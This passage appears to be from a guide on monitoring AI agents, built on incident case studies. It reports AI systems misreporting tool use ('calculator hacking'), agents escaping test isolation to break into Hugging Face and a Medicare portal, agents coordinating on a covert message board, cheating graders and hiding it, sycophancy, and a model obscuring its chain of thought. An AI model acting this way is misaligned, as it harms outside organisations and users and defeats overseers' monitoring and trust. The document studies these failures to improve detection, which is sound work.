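| Faults make Claude's answers worse, August 2025 | Public use | Benchmarks, safety tests, performance | Users | Weeks before Anthropic opened an investigation |
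| GPT-5.1 pretends to search the web | Public use | Known kinds of misbehaviour | OpenAI | Until after release |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Testing | Network and account activity | Hugging Face | Nine days before OpenAI made the connection |
| An agent enters a Medicare portal, June 2026 | Testing | Nothing that raised an alert | OpenAI | Almost eight weeks |

We can't tell from these cases how often monitoring works, because companies choose which failures to describe, and some become public in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm its agents' attack on a wiki until Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

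### Misbehaviour that nobody was counting

Replaying past conversations can reveal failures that no existing metric tracks. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic but presented this as a web search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". This was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the releases OpenAI studied.

The checks that work well for invented tool calls would have missed it, because the browser tool exists, the arguments are valid and the call succeeds. If the arithmetic is right, the user has no reason to complain. An operator can count such calls only after somebody has noticed that a search call can be used for something other than searching.

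OpenAI's automated auditing looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in simulated replies instead of counting known ones. OpenAI applied it to past releases and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before launch. This was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it analysed. The result is encouraging, but it is one success in hindsight, and the audit may have missed other kinds of misalignment. Like any replay of past conversations, it is also likely to miss rare failures.

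Even after a new behaviour has been identified, it is still necessary to count how often it occurs in live use, because OpenAI's simulation later badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would show the same behaviour.

### An average that hid the affected users

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

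By then, two more faults had appeared. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but staff didn't immediately link them to it. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

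A simple calculation shows why an average can hide such a fault. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, but 30% of those from the wrong servers are. (Anthropic doesn't report the real figures.)

| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Bad answers overall |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| 0.8% | 5.2% |
| 16% | 9.0% |

A test of 1,000 random requests has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so it could detect the fault at its worst but not in its first weeks. If the log recorded which server produced each answer, the operator could compare the 30% rate on the wrong servers with the 5% rate on the others, and about 50 answers from the wrong servers would be enough to show the difference. The refund agent's decision record should therefore include the server as well as the model version.

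Here too, the choice of denominator changes how widespread the problem looks. The routing error never affected more than 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

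Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline that users reported. The company says this was because the tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. These rules protect customers, but they made complaints more important, because complaints gave engineers examples to examine.

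The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Perplexity could easily have missed this if it was calculated from the same faulty probabilities, because the stray characters would have looked like a confident choice. A simple search for unexpected characters would be more useful, and Anthropic has since added such tests to its release process. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which can reveal routing errors that tests run only on correctly configured servers would miss.

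### Alerts that didn't stop the agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) describes several earlier signals:

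| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the test and advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
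| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service, which agents had taken over | Staff shut down the service and added restrictions; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the test about five and a half hours later |
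| 20 July | Stolen credentials and account names matched Hugging Face's findings | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

The agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI discovered its own part almost by accident. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity against OpenAI's internal systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

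The main failure was therefore in the response to alerts, rather than a lack of them. On 27 June, the security tool raised a valid alert and responders correctly identified the source, but they let the agents continue. A more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision. OpenAI acknowledges in its account that staff did not yet understand what the message board and internet access meant for containment. Each team also had only part of the information, so the people who investigated the failed service in July couldn't build on what another team had seen in May.

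Coverage was also a problem. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on its staff's coding agents, and the 99.9% coverage it announced in March referred to that traffic. A high coverage rate doesn't show whether runs outside the traffic it measures are monitored. OpenAI now aims to monitor every run in which a model has tools.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents used the message board from 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). A monitor that judges each run separately could easily miss coordination on this scale, because each trace contains only one agent's part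 in it.

OpenAI later found patterns in its records that more detailed counts could have revealed. In its internal tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A separate count for unsolved tasks would have been much more informative than an average over all tasks.

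Monitoring that counts all cases equally can miss a rise in severity. During one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, became much more common.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the models often wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated grader. But OpenAI used hindsight to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. If it improved the monitor the same way, catching this incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one. Wu's detector, for example, recognised past fabrications but missed new ones.

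The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule would have required a pause on 27 June, since the alert was real.

The incident doesn't show how often customers' agents would do the same. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents compromised outside systems less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its Codex product.

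### A breach discovered in old records

The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI found it later. An unreleased model under evaluation was researching medical spending when it gained access to non-public statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and messages:

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
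|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach while searching the records of billions of earlier runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia hadn't noticed anything. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

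OpenAI had documented the breach at least 29 days before it told the agency, so better detection would not have shortened that part of the 88-day delay. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him saying it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

Since then, OpenAI has added an alarm that goes off during tests if a model uses the internet in a forbidden way. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's claim that the alarm let the company warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but the warning still came after the hack.

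The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It is searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and reviewing tests dating back to November 2025. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would rise steeply during such a search even if agents had stopped misbehaving months earlier. Operators should record both when an action happened and when somebody found it.

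Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website, though its search may have missed some.

Operators can investigate a problem discovered late only if they still have the records. If the refund agent's operator deleted traces after 30 days, it would have no early traces to examine when a problem came to light on day 54. Keeping everything would increase the privacy risk, so the operator could store tool calls and decisions for longer than customers' messages.

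### When users reward the wrong behaviour

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the usual tests generally looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because users had responded positively.

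By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a brief fault could reach many of them.

User ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, besides being a misleading measure of the update's results. Training for the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it didn't establish how much the ratings contributed. Several changes had looked beneficial separately but may have caused the problem in combination, as with the new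 model and new system prompt that together raised the refund agent's refusals.

The refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 customers rate their conversations, and 100 of them wrongly believe that the company owes them a refund.

| | Old agent corrects them | New agent agrees with them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from the 100 mistaken customers | 20 | 90 |
| Approval from the other 900 | 720 | 720 |
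| Overall approval rate | 74% | 81% |

The approval rate rises by seven percentage points, and the whole increase comes from false answers. More ratings would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't reveal the problem. To find it, the company would have to check whether the answers customers liked were true.

Before the rollback, OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Afterwards, it committed to treating these behaviours as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the evidence of a problem came from imperfect measures or testers' judgement.

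### When a signal becomes a target

OpenAI used the GPT-4o ratings both to train the model and to judge the result. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved. This problem, often called Goodhart's law, can affect any signal that a team has to improve.

| Target | A real improvement | An easier way to reach it | What would reveal the difference |
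|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hallucinations | Correct the refund policy in the document store | Stop mentioning refund periods | The number of correct claims per answer |
| Fewer refusals | Stop refusing permitted requests | Allow prohibited ones | A random sample of allowed requests |
| Higher approval | Solve more customers' problems | Agree with mistaken customers | A check of the best-rated answers |
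| Fewer alerts | Reduce violations | Raise the alert threshold | Planted violations |

For example, if a manager wanted to cut the refund agent's daily refusals from 1,900 to 1,200, the team could eliminate 700 false refusals or let 700 more prohibited requests through.

A team can unintentionally weaken a detector by repeatedly choosing the agent version the detector flags least. Suppose the true hallucination rate stays at 2%, but the chosen version's errors are harder to detect, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. If specificity stays at 95%, the flagged rate drops from 6.5% to 5.7%. An operator who applied the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old sensitivity would get 0.9% and wrongly conclude that hallucinations had more than halved.

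Training can push a model in this direction much harder than a team can by comparing a few versions. In the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents were sometimes rewarded for answers they got by cheating, and that this became more common as training continued. Some models also tried to hide the cheating from the automated grader. These attempts didn't affect the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read, and there was little sign that models had tried to deceive human reviewers. Greenblatt's summary describes agents that spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheated answers.

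A company can penalise a model during training whenever a monitor flags it. The number of flags will then fall whether the model stops the behaviour or learns a form of it that the monitor doesn't recognise. OpenAI plans to expand both its monitoring and its use of graders that discourage misaligned behaviour in training. If it used the same grader for both, a drop in that grader's flags would be weak evidence of better behaviour. OpenAI also warns that its search for new misbehaviour relies partly on readable reasoning and could fail if models learn to obscure their intent. It has found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and puts less incriminating information in it, although the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to do so.

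The refund agent's company could reduce the problem by tuning the agent with one detector and measuring the result with both a second detector and the 200 random replies that staff read each day. It would also have to limit how often the team saw the second detector's results, because if the team kept choosing the version that scored best on it, they would in effect be tuning the agent to that detector too.
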